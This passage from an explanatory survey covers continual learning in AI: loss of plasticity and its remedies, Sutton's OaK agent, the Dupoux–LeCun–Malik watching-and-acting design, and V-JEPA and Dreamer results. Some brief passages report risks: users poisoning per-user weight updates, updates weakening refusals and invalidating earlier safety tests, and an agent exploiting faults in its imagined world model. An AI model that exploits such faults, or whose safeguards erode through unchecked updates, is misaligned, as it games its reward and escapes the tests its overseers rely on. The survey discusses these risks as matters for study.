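- **Refusing to discuss certain people or things.** The models learned to refuse, but their scores on questions about related subjects fell by roughly 9 to 20 points.

All these texts were short. The 50 facts total only about 800 tokens, so a user could leave them in the prompt. The test does show that 50 successive changes need not ruin a model, but a person learns far more than 50 facts in a year at work.

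A model may also learn to choose where to store new information. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a model with 7 billion weights read a passage and choose up to ten of its layers to update. They rewarded choices that helped it learn the passage without forgetting earlier ones, and it retained more than a model fine-tuned in the usual way. This partly answers Liu's complaint that researchers have to work out which part of a model to change, although Wang and colleagues still chose the passages.

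### The prediction for 2026

In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed with him on Patel's podcast. In August 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said there was some evidence that the problem is "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The publication Transformer, which reported these views, also quoted the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought language models would transform society even without continual learning.

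As of early December 2026, the published evidence does not show that Douglas was right, although that judgment depends heavily on what counts as "satisfying". If saved notes count, models have improved enormously. They can now keep track of long tasks, and Hippocam got better at its work with practice. The mathematical results of 2026 also support Mowshowitz.

If the weights have to change, the evidence falls well short of showing that software can learn as the brain does. The published tests of Hope and of the sleep system used models with at most 8 billion weights. Cortex worked on models with up to 120 billion weights, but with no more than about 5,000 tokens of new material at a time. None of these studies followed a model through months of real work. In May, Dennis and colleagues wrote that the overwhelming majority of commercial assistants still did not update their weights for each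 user. An AI company may have a better method that it has not published.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos in January 2026 that even a method that worked well could invalidate earlier safety tests. In Cortex, for example, a developer who checked only whether GPT-OSS-20B had learned the household tasks would have called the update a success and missed the loss of most of its other measured abilities.

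Users can also teach a model the wrong things. Transformer points out that if every conversation changed the weights, malicious users could easily make a model racist. An honest user's mistakes could end up in the weights too. Dennis and colleagues did not measure whether their training weakened the model's refusals of dangerous requests, or its general abilities. They recommend that anyone deploying such a system test every adapter. If each user has a separate adapter that changes every night, each one would need new tests every night, and the $5 does not include that testing.

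A false or malicious note can still change the behaviour of an assistant whose weights are frozen. A person can find and delete that note, whereas nobody can reliably remove a single lesson from a network's weights. Adapters are a partial remedy because the developer can switch one off and return to the model that passed the original tests, but the user then loses everything the adapter had learned, including the useful parts.

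## Networks that lose the ability to learn, and Oak Lab's remedy

Hope, Cortex and the other systems that update a model's weights are designed to add new knowledge without erasing the old. But a network that trains for long enough can also get worse at learning anything new, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. Richard Sutton helped demonstrate it in 2024, and in July 2026 he co-founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning.

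Suppose a network learns to recognize Polish road signs and then trains on Thai ones. If it can no longer recognize the Polish signs, it has suffered catastrophic forgetting. If it reaches only 75% on the Thai signs when the same training would get a new network to 90%, it has lost plasticity. Resetting all its weights would restore its plasticity but erase everything it knew, so fixing one problem does not fix the other. Amii, a research institute in Alberta, points out that a network without plasticity also fails to relearn what it has forgotten.

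### Two thousand pairs of pictures

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, measured the loss of learning ability using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The team, which included Sutton, paired up 1,000 kinds of object to make a long series of small tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. For each pair, a network trained on 1,200 small images and was tested on 200 others. The pairs stayed about equally hard, so a falling score meant the network was learning less from the same amount of training.

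The networks were up to 88% accurate on early pairs. By the 2,000th pair, they did about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers and can only add up weighted pixel values. The team's 2023 preprint, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, reports a fall from 89% to 77%. Well-tuned networks often improved over the first few tasks before they declined, so an experiment with only ten tasks could easily miss the problem.

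In another test, a network started with five kinds of picture and received five more at a time until it had 100, while still training on all the earlier ones. At first it did better than a new network trained from scratch on the same pictures, but it fell behind after 40 kinds and ended with 5% lower accuracy.

The worst failure came in reinforcement learning. An ant-like simulated robot with eight joints earned rewards for moving forwards efficiently, and the researchers changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. PPO, the widely used algorithm that GRPO simplifies, learned to walk at the first friction level and then did worse with each change. Even when the friction stayed constant, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot failed every attempt. A reinforcement learner's data changes whenever its behaviour does,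 so it has to keep adapting even in a fixed environment.

### Dead units and large weights

Dohare and colleagues found three changes inside networks that had lost plasticity. First, many units had died. The most common type of unit outputs zero when its weighted inputs sum to less than zero. If that happens for every example, backpropagation calculates a correction of zero for the unit's incoming weights, so the unit can no longer learn. In a long series of tasks with handwritten digits, up to a quarter of the units died. With Adam, a popular method for setting the size of each weight change, the share reached about 60%.

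The weights had also grown, which tends to slow learning, and many of the surviving units had come to do nearly the same job. These changes don't fully explain the loss of plasticity, because dropout, a common technique that switches units off at random during training, made the loss worse without worsening any of the three measures. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) adds the clue that deep networks made only of linear units do not lose plasticity, though they can represent only very simple relationships.

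### Replacing the least useful units

A new network starts with small random weights and varied units, and ordinary training gradually uses up this variety. Continual backpropagation, the remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, keeps adding some back. It gives each unit a usefulness score, *u*, and updates it at every step:

new *u* = 0.99 × old *u* + 0.01 × |*h*| × Σ|*w*|

Here *h* is the unit's output and the sum runs over its outgoing weights. A unit scores highly if it is active and its outgoing weights are large in magnitude. If unit A outputs 2 through weights of 0.5 and −0.3, it contributes 2 × (0.5 + 0.3), or 1.6. Unit B outputs 0.1 through weights of 0.9 and 0.4, and contributes 0.13. Unit C also used to contribute 1.6, but it has just died. Its score falls by 1% a step and drops below B's after about 250 steps, which makes C the first candidate for replacement.

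After each ordinary weight update, the algorithm does the following in every layer:

1. It updates the score and age of each unit.
2. It sets aside units that are too young to judge. The minimum age was 100 updates in the ImageNet test and 1,000 in the test with 100 kinds of picture.
3. It replaces a tiny fraction of the rest, starting with the least useful. In a layer of 512 units, a rate of one in 100,000 per step means one replacement about every 200 steps.
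4. It gives the replaced unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero.

Because the outgoing weights start at zero, the new unit does not change the network's answers at first. Backpropagation then strengthens those weights if the unit's output helps. The new unit also starts with a score of zero, so without the age limit the algorithm would immediately replace it.

Continual backpropagation did best in the ImageNet series and eliminated the loss of learning ability in the test with 100 kinds of picture. On the unchanging floor, the robot kept improving throughout 50 million steps, but the researchers had to add a small penalty on large weights to make the method reliable.

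Simpler remedies did well in some of the tests. A penalty on large weights alone kept performance improving over at least 5,000 ImageNet pairs. Shrink and Perturb, a method that shrinks all the weights and adds a little random noise, also worked in that test. In the test with 100 kinds of picture, it reduced the loss of learning ability but did not prevent it. In the robot test, the penalty alone made the weights so small that the agent could not keep to a good way of walking.

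### How loosely this resembles the brain

The word "plasticity" comes from neuroscience, where it means the brain's ability to adapt its structure and form new connections. Neurons in adult animals keep growing new synapses and losing old ones. Like continual backpropagation, this turnover adds new connections while leaving most existing ones in place.

The parallel mostly ends there. The brain mainly replaces single synapses, while the algorithm replaces a unit together with all its connections. The algorithm also ranks every unit in a layer to find the least useful, which no known brain process does. Dohare and colleagues compare their method to trial and error in evolution and behaviour, and trace it to Pandemonium, a pattern-recognition program from 1959. A later method, Selective Weight Reinitialization, resets individual weights, which is somewhat closer to how the brain replaces synapses.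 Neither method's success in software is evidence that synapse turnover keeps brains able to learn.

### Signs of the same loss in language models

The 2024 experiments left out large language models because a systematic study would have cost too much. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) tested eight small ones, with 5 million to 314 million weights outside the tables that encode words. The researchers trained each model on 5 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French and five other languages, and then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese to see how quickly it learned, then discarded the copy.

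All eight models eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest declined from the first cycle onwards, while a model with 83 million weights declined only after the seventh. Practice with other languages initially helped the larger models, improving the largest one's learning of Vietnamese by more than 1.5% before the trend reversed. These effects are much smaller than the collapse of the walking robot.

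The researchers fitted a formula for when the decline begins:

*T* = 0.000013 × *P*^0.8269

*P* is the number of weights and *T* is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. A model ten times larger can therefore train for about 6.7 times as long before it begins to decline. The table applies the formula to larger models. The comparisons for the first two sizes come from *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025).

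| Weights | Decline predicted after | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.8 trillion tokens | OLMo-1B did worse after fine-tuning once it had read more than 2.5 trillion |
| 7 billion | 9 trillion tokens | Models of this size showed no consistent problem up to 3 trillion |
| 8 billion | 10 trillion tokens | Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 540 trillion tokens | DeepSeek trained its 671-billion-weight network on 14.8 trillion |

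If the formula holds, the risk is to small models trained for a very long time, and the largest models are far from the limit. This is very uncertain, because the model in the last row is more than 3,000 times the size of the largest one tested. Springer and colleagues also explain their result differently. They found that long training made a model's existing abilities more fragile, so fine-tuning destroyed more of them, which is closer to forgetting than to an inability to learn.

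Among the models in Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' study that trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, the three smallest also declined, so alternating between languages was not the whole cause. The researchers also found no reliable warning sign inside the networks. In one model, more than 95% of the units in a single layer had become almost inactive, but another model was losing plasticity faster without accumulating inactive units. Continual backpropagation replaces little-used units, so it may not help if something else is causing the decline.

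Before reinforcement learning, nearly all developers train a model to imitate good answers. *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that too much of this training can make reinforcement learning less effective. The study gave a model with 4 billion weights either 2 or 32 passes through the same mathematics solutions. At that point, the two versions scored about the same on a mathematics test, 15.2% and 15.8%. But the version with 32 passes gave such high probability to its top choice for each next word that its attempts varied little, and it gained much less from reinforcement learning.

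### Cheaper remedies for language models

Liu and colleagues restored much of the lost ability without repeating the training. They blended the overtrained weights with those of the original model, for example half and half, and then reset the units that contributed most to the overconfident predictions. Reinforcement learning then worked again, and the model did better on unfamiliar kinds of task than one whose imitation training had been stopped at the right time.

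Developers may also be able to prevent some of the loss by increasing weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. Many developers use a strength of 0.1. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion weights at different strengths and then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. On the reasoning tasks, a strength of 1.0 gave the best results after ordinary amounts of training, and 0.3 after much longer training. Some models with stronger decay predicted text worse but learned more from fine-tuning. A developer who picks the model that predicts text best may therefore get one that learns less from fine-tuning.

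A strong reset erases useful knowledge, while a weak one does little to restore the network's ability to learn. Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, balance the two by looking for the weights closest to the current ones that also spread signals evenly through the network, as good starting weights do. Their method added less than 1% to training time and outperformed the standard resets on images, games and a language model with 100 million weights.

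These results suggest that loss of plasticity is manageable in the two-stage training that companies use now, but they don't show that the same remedies would keep working through the hundreds of changes faced by a network that never stops learning. The weight-decay study tested only one round of fine-tuning at a time, and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues saw plasticity decline even with weight decay set to 0.1.

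### An agent that sets its own problems

Continual backpropagation keeps a network able to learn but does not determine what it should learn. OaK (Options and Knowledge) is Sutton's design for a complete agent. *Rich Sutton's OaK Architecture Summary* (2025) describes it as a conceptual framework rather than a specific algorithm. The agent starts without human examples and learns from the consequences of its actions, as in the "Era of Experience" essay.

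Its central idea is that an agent can invent smaller problems for itself. MIT CSAIL, in an abstract for one of Sutton's lectures, lists five steps. An invented household robot, rewarded for setting the table, shows how they might work:

1. **Create a feature.** From its camera images, the robot learns to detect whether a drawer is open.
2. **Set a subproblem.** It gives itself the goal of getting the drawer open.
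3. **Learn a skill.** By trial and error, it learns to pull the handle and to stop once the drawer is open. Researchers call a skill with its own stopping rule an option.
4. **Learn a model of the skill.** It learns to predict the result, for instance that the drawer will be open in four seconds and the cutlery within reach.
5. **Plan with the model.** It can now plan in terms of opening the drawer and taking out a fork, instead of thousands of small motor movements.

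The robot can then use what it has learned to create more features, such as whether the table is fully set, which let it work with longer and longer steps. MuZero also planned with a learned model, but it planned one game move at a time and never set its own goals.

*The Oak Architecture*, Sutton's NeurIPS abstract for another talk, describes an OaK agent in which every part learns all the time and every weight has its own learning rate, which the agent also learns. In principle, this could reduce forgetting. A weight that encodes something lasting, such as how hard to grip a glass, could change slowly, while one that encodes something temporary, such as where the scissors are, could change quickly.

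### The "big world" hypothesis

Sutton and Khurram Javed, his co-founder and former student, justify this constant learning with the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent can therefore never have a complete and permanently correct model of the world, so it must rely on approximations and keep revising them as its circumstances change. A delivery driver, for example, can work from a rough idea of the traffic but has to notice when a bridge closes.

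Dohare and colleagues built a tiny version of such a world. A network with only five hidden units had to predict the output of a fixed network with 100, while the inputs slowly changed. The small network could not represent the larger one's whole rule, so it could at best follow the part that mattered for the current inputs. It did well at first and then got worse with all six types of unit they tried.

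A simulation described in Rice Business Wisdom's *How Does AI Decide What Is Worth Remembering?* also supports the hypothesis. An agent that stored its last 1,000 examples did as well as one that stored a million, as long as old tasks never came back. When the researchers limited computing power more strictly, the agents with larger memories lost plasticity.

The hypothesis is a good reason to update an agent after its release. But every update may not need to change the weights, since a language model can read about the closed bridge in its prompt. The hypothesis is also compatible with starting from human knowledge, which is one way to begin with better approximations.

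### Oak Lab's goals and its evidence

Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, an AI company founded by the programmer John Carmack, to start Oak Lab in Toronto. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab* quotes Sutton as calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and saying they need fundamentally new ideas. In their Sequoia Capital interview, the two founders call synthetic data (training material made by other models) "a big mistake". They aim to build a mind with a trillion weights that keeps learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

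Continual backpropagation is the best-tested part of the plan. It eliminated loss of plasticity in an image network with roughly 11 million weights, about 90,000 times fewer than the target. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes a comparison of Oak Lab's NetworkIDBD method with standard gradient descent, but this tests a learning rule, not a complete agent. Oak Lab has not published an agent that carries out all five steps of OaK at anything near the target scale. The 20-watt figure is a goal.

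Sutton's statement that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" goes beyond the 2024 experiments. According to Sequoia's summary, the cure would come from the ideas behind continual backpropagation. But in the ImageNet test the network never went back to old pairs, and in the test with 100 kinds of picture it kept training on all the old kinds. Dohare and colleagues designed the second test that way to study plasticity separately from forgetting.

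Other work gives Sutton some support. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) concludes that learning does not have to cause forgetting. A model forgot far less when it generated text resembling its original training data and rehearsed it alongside the new material, provided it had enough capacity. Most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million weights and a single new task. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, considers access to old data during training the most reliable protection against forgetting. The Next Web reports that Oak Lab intends to work without storing or replaying data. Oak Lab would then have to prevent forgetting without the method that has worked best so far, which the brain also seems to use.

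### The case for starting with human data

Sutton objects that language models imitate well but cannot judge their own output, which he thinks makes real discovery impossible. The proofs of 2026 count against his claim about discovery, at least where a program can check the result. Liu and colleagues' experiment partly supports his suspicion of imitation, since too much of it left a model hard to improve by trial and error. But too little imitation was also a problem, as a version that stopped imitating earlier scored only 9.7% on the same mathematics test, against 15.2% after two passes.

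In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel put the opposing view to Sutton that language models could be the foundation for later learning from experience. DeepSeek's results show why this is plausible. Because its network had already been trained on text, it had some successes for GRPO to reinforce, whereas a network with random weights would have had almost none. OaK's subproblems might get around this by rewarding smaller achievements, but nobody has shown that they can take a system from opening drawers to proving theorems. People also rely on what others have written to make that progress, which is why a student can learn in an afternoon what took mathematicians centuries.

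Continual backpropagation can in principle run on any network, including one already trained on much of the internet. If Oak Lab finds a way to learn continually without forgetting, its competitors could try it on a language model, and an agent that started untrained would have to catch up with what that model had already learned.

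## Learning by watching and acting: the Dupoux, LeCun and Malik design

Sutton's OaK agent would learn everything from its own actions. Animals also learn a great deal by watching, and they switch between watching and trying without being told to. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) propose a design that would do the same. System A learns from observation, System B learns from action, and System M decides when to use each and what to learn from. Working programs already do much of what Systems A and B are meant to do, but System M exists only as a sketch.

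### How an infant might learn to grasp

System A looks for regularities in sensory input and learns to predict what comes next, as self-supervised learning does. Infants seem to learn about faces this way. At six months they can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months they have specialized in human faces and can no longer tell monkey faces apart. Observation alone gives System A no way to choose what to look at, and it makes causes hard to distinguish from coincidences.

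System B covers reinforcement learning and planning. Infants learn to walk largely by trial and error, rolling and crawling before they take a step. The system's weaknesses are that it needs a reward and a great many attempts.

Each system can make up for some of the other's weaknesses. System A can give System B a simplified picture of the world, a model to plan with, and a reward for curiosity, such as a bonus for finding something System A failed to predict. System B can direct the eyes and hands toward whatever System A most needs to learn about.

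System M monitors a few summary signals, without handling images or movements itself, and uses them to connect or disconnect Systems A and B, the senses, the muscles and a memory of past events. Some signals show how uncertain or mistaken A and B are. Others come from inborn detectors for things like a direct gaze or a looming object, or from bodily states such as tiredness and pain. The table applies this to an invented example of an infant with a rattle.

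| What System M detects | What it switches on | What the infant does |
|---|---|---|
| A parent's face and gaze | Learning in System A, from the eyes | Watches the parent pick up the rattle |
| Poor predictions about the infant's own hand | Exploration in System B, with the results going to System A | Bats at the rattle and sometimes touches it |
| Predictions that are now fairly reliable | Planning in System B, using System A's model | Reaches for the handle and closes its fingers |
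| Tiredness | Replay from memory, with senses and muscles disconnected | Sleeps while both systems learn from the day's attempts |

The order can change. If the parent hands over a slippery ball, the predictions get worse and System M switches the infant back to exploring.

Dupoux and colleagues propose that evolution fixes System M's rules and that only Systems A and B learn during a lifetime. They concede that this may seem extreme, since people learn how to study at school. They answer that a fixed rule, such as paying attention to trusted teachers, could still lead a child to new ways of learning.

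### The people who do System M's job

In current AI, engineers make these decisions. They collect and filter the data, choose the order of the training stages, write the rewards, watch for problems and decide when to stop. A language model is trained on text prediction before reinforcement learning because its developers chose that order, and it cannot return to text prediction when reinforcement learning goes badly. Dupoux and colleagues conclude that researchers, engineers and students currently do the job of System M.

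Bing Liu raised part of this complaint against Nested Learning, and it applies equally to the adapters that Dennis and colleagues trained.

### Predicting video without predicting pixels

The best-known attempt at System A is a series of video models from Meta, where LeCun worked until November 2025, built on the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained one of these models by hiding patches of a video. An encoder network turns the visible patches into lists of numbers that describe them, and a predictor network uses these to estimate the lists for the hidden patches.

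Suppose a video shows someone carrying a cup across a lawn on a windy day. A model that predicts pixels has to guess the position of every blade of grass, which is impossible. V-JEPA 2 predicts only a description, which can include the path of the cup and leave out the individual blades. Its loss is

*L* = |*P*(*E*(*x*), *m*) − *E*′(*y*)|

Here *x* is the visible part of the video, *y* is the full video, *m* marks the positions of the hidden patches, *E* is the encoder and *P* is the predictor. The loss counts only the hidden patches. The networks could make the loss zero by giving every patch the same description. To prevent this, the target comes from *E*′, a copy of the encoder whose weights are a slow-moving average of *E*'s weights, and backpropagation does not pass through that copy.

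MuZero's internal states also leave out details that don't matter, but MuZero used rewards and search results to learn which details do. V-JEPA 2 learned without rewards, from more than 1 million hours of video, most of it from YouTube.

The researchers then froze the encoder, which has about 1 billion weights, and tested what it had learned. In one test, the system had to predict the next action in videos of people cooking that stopped a second before the action began. With a small extra network trained on labelled examples, its top five predictions included the right action 39.7% of the time, averaged over the types of action, compared with 27.6% for the previous best system. Accuracy fell when it had to predict further ahead.

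### Sixty-two hours with a robot arm

Watching videos doesn't teach a network what its own movements will do. Assran and colleagues therefore trained a new predictor on 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people operated by remote control. It learned to predict the next description of the scene from the current description and the arm's movement.

The system chooses its movements using a photograph of the goal. It generates 800 possible movements, predicts the result of each, and selects those whose predicted results are closest to the description of the photograph. It then samples new movements near the selected ones. After ten rounds, it makes one movement, observes the scene again and starts over. Each movement takes 16 seconds to plan.

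The researchers tested it in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a robot model that imitates demonstrations.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a cup already in the gripper | 75% | 15% |
| Move a box already in the gripper | 75% | 70% |
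| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The robot succeeded far more often at picking up and placing the box than at just grasping it, even though the longer task includes grasping. With only twenty trials per task, luck could explain much of the difference. The researchers also gave more help with the longer task. They supplied three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place, and fixed the number of movements for each stage. They tried camera positions by hand until one worked, limited each movement to about 13 centimetres, and chose how much weight to give each source of video in training. Nobody had to write a reward, but people still made many of the choices that the design assigns to System M.

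In one of the laboratories, Assran and colleagues also tested Cosmos, a model that plans by generating video. It needed four minutes per movement and never completed a pick-and-place task. To save time, they let it consider only a tenth as many movements per round. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the speed of abstract prediction than for its accuracy.

### What a hundred times more robot data bought

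Two successors appeared in 2026. In *V-JEPA 2.1*, Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) made the visible patches count in training as well as the hidden ones, so that the descriptions would record more precisely where things are. They report that this raised a real robot's grasping success by 20 percentage points over the earlier system.

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, kept that encoder and trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion weights. Their data covered 12 kinds of robot and 6,692 hours of recorded action, more than 100 times V-JEPA 2's 62 hours. The prediction error fell along a smooth curve as they used more computation:

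*L*(*C*) = *A* × *C*^(*α* − *γ* ln *C*) + *E*

*C* is the amount of computation and *E* is the error that no amount of computation removes. The researchers fitted *A*, *α*, *γ* and *E* to their results. (Here *α* and *γ* are not the learning rate and discount factor from earlier formulas.) Models with a lower error also did better at controlling robots. Models with at least 2 billion weights kept the gripper closed after grasping an object, while smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object. RoboJEPA needed only one photograph of the final goal.

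Developers can therefore expect world models for robots to improve predictably with scale, much as language models have. But Zholus and colleagues used far more robot experience than the 62 hours that made V-JEPA 2 seem data-efficient.

### Practising in an imagined Minecraft

Dreamer, a series of programs from a team led by Danijar Hafner, combines a world model with reinforcement learning. The team has tested it on Minecraft, a video game set in a randomly generated world of blocks. To get a diamond, a player has to cut wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a better one, and then find and smelt iron for a third. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

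Dreamer 3 was the first program to find diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human examples, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). It did so within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. A direct readout of its inventory and simplified commands for making tools made the task somewhat easier.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, set Dreamer 4 a different challenge. It had to learn entirely from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without touching the game until the final test. Training had three stages:

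1. **Build a world model.** The program learns to compress each screen image and to predict the next one from the earlier images and the player's actions.
2. **Imitate and score.** It learns to copy what the players did, and to predict when they completed a task such as mining iron. The game's event logs supply the answers.
3. **Practise in imagination.** Starting from a recorded moment, the program acts, the world model generates the consequences, and the predicted rewards drive reinforcement learning. A penalty keeps the program from drifting too far from human play.

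In its third training stage, Dreamer 4 uses TD learning to predict future reward. Its discount factor is 0.997 per frame, so a reward one second away counts for 94% as much as an immediate one, compared with 53% in the mouse dopamine circuit. But a reward a minute away counts for only about 3%, and a diamond 20 minutes away would be worth almost nothing, which explains why the program needed help with the intermediate goals.

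The table shows how often different programs reached each goal in 1,000 one-hour games.

| Goal | Imitation alone | Imitation, starting from the language-and-image model Gemma 3 | Imitation, starting from the world model | Dreamer 4, with imagined practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8% | 76.7% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ingot | 4.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6% | 11.2% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
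| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

The last two columns differ only in the imagined practice, so comparing them shows its effect. Practice barely changed the success rate for the stone pickaxe but raised the rate for the iron pickaxe by 12 points. Dreamer 4 found diamonds in only seven of its games. Hafner and colleagues had also given it a list of 25 steps to follow, starting with ten logs and ending with diamonds, and made sure half its training clips showed a player completing one of the tasks.

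Another of their experiments supports the idea that System A can do much of the learning that System B would otherwise have to do. They trained the world model on all 2,541 hours of video but included the players' actions for only 100 of those hours. The model still gained most of the accuracy it would have gained from having the actions for every hour.

### When the dream stops matching the game

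Dreamer 4's world model covers less than ten seconds of the past, and objects in its imagined inventory sometimes change. A program that practises in a faulty model may learn to exploit the faults. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) describes this in a battle game with ten heroes. A program trained only in imagined games won 70.2% of its real games when playing on one of the two sides. With further training, its real win rate fell to nearly zero within a few updates, although it seemed to improve steadily in the imagined games.

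The remedy was to let the program play the real game and correct the world model in the situations it got into. This raised the real win rate by about 9 points. The method is called Dyna, after a design that Sutton published in 1991. System M would similarly have to decide when to stop imagining and go back to the world. It would need a separate check against reality to do this, because the program's own score could not show that anything was wrong.

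### Monty and the theory of cortical columns

V-JEPA and Dreamer borrow general ideas from animal learning but run on ordinary transformers. Monty, a program from the Thousand Brains Project, follows Jeff Hawkins and colleagues' theory that each cortical column, a small vertical section of the cortex, learns its own models of whole objects by combining what it senses with how the sensor is moving. One piece of evidence for the theory is that columns throughout the cortex send signals to regions that control movement.

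Monty consists of learning modules modelled on these columns. Suppose a small sensor feeding one module moves over a mug. It detects a curved surface, then a rim 8 centimetres higher, then a handle to the side. The module stores each feature with its position on the object. To identify an object later, it rules out candidates as the sensor moves. Detecting a handle at that position, for example, rules out a bowl. Several modules can identify the object sooner by sharing their conclusions. Monty can add a new object by storing new points, which avoids catastrophic forgetting.

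*Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) contains the first quantitative tests of Monty. Monty learned 77 household objects in simulation, and had to recognize them and work out which way they were facing. That is very little material compared with a million hours of video, and the tests did not include planning a long task or using language. Monty's developers call it a "simple, first-generation implementation" in *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024). Monty shows that a design based on columns can learn objects through movement. Its resemblance to the cortex does not help to show whether it can learn much else, which is still an open question.

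### Twenty hours behind the wheel

LeCun often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while machines need far more. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several cities, so the comparison is about how fast machines learn to drive rather than whether they can.

The usual reply is that the teenager doesn't start from nothing. A 17-year-old has been awake for roughly 100,000 hours, watching things move, walking, cycling and riding in cars. The teenager also has a brain shaped by evolution and an instructor who can briefly explain a mistake. LeCun would accept most of this, because he argues that earlier learning about the world makes the 20 hours sufficient. The reply rebuts only the crude version of the comparison, which sets the teenager's 20 hours against everything a machine has learned from.

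A fairer comparison is with systems that also watch first and act later. V-JEPA 2 trained on a million hours of video and then 62 hours with a robot arm, an even more lopsided ratio than the teenager's. But the teenager learns to drive through a town, while V-JEPA 2 could grasp a box in a quarter of its attempts. Some of the difference may arise because a child spends the earlier hours acting as well as watching, and sees the results of its own choices, whereas V-JEPA 2 trained on other people's videos. No experiment has yet separated the effect of this experience from the teenager's other advantages.

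### Whether intelligence needs a body

After leaving Meta, LeCun founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), which has raised $1.03 billion to build world models. He holds that real intelligence begins with action, not words. He expects language models to be useful for writing code but told Wired that this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that he was still calling language models a dead end in July.

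The results of 2026 count heavily against the strongest version of this view. Language models without bodies proved theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove. GPT-6.2 Astra learned unfamiliar games by acting in them, using only key presses and clicks. People born with severe paralysis can grow up with normal intelligence, which shows that intelligence can develop without moving one's limbs. Their case doesn't show that it can develop without any interaction, because they can still see, hear and influence those around them.

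The Minecraft table offers some support for LeCun. Gemma 3 was trained with far more data and computation than Dreamer 4's world model, including many images, yet it was a worse starting point for learning to play. Predicting video seems to teach something useful for action that text and still images do not. But the comparison was not quite even, because the world model was trained on all the Minecraft recordings and the Gemma 3 agent only on selected clips.

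A superintelligence would have to be good at cognitive tasks that depend on physical understanding, such as planning an operation or working out why a machine keeps jamming. It would need to learn about the physical world, which it could do from video, simulations or recordings made by robots, as RoboJEPA does with 12 kinds of body. So it may need a lot of data about bodies without needing a body of its own.

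### The missing controller

Nobody appears to have built System M. Researchers have built parts of it, such as the version of DQN that replayed surprising experiences more often and a 2017 program that decided how long to simulate before acting. Dupoux and colleagues note that no one has combined such parts into a single controller that selects data, adjusts rewards and switches between modes of learning.

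Dupoux, LeCun and Malik suggest finding System M by imitating evolution. An inner loop would simulate a lifetime in which A and B learn under a fixed System M. An outer loop would score that lifetime and adjust System M and the starting weights of A and B for the next one. Oh and colleagues used a similar pair of loops to discover their learning rule, but they were looking for a way to learn from rewards, not a complete controller. The method would need an enormous amount of computation, because each lifetime provides only one score and the search may need millions. If every lifetime were as long as Dreamer 3's 1,400 hours of Minecraft, a million of them would add up to 160,000 years of play.

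Dupoux and colleagues think that fully autonomous learning of this breadth is probably decades away. It could come sooner if AI agents take over the engineers' work. An agent that chose another model's data and adjusted its training would do part of System M's job from outside that model.

Either way, the controller would need close supervision, because it would control what the system learns from and what counts as a reward. Dupoux and colleagues want people to be able to inspect System M and overrule it. They point out that evolution selected animals for reproduction, but animals mostly pursue stand-ins for it, such as play and exploration, and sometimes develop addictions. Software that learned from similar internal signals could go wrong in similar ways.

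## Steven Byrnes's two-part model of the brain as a design for AI

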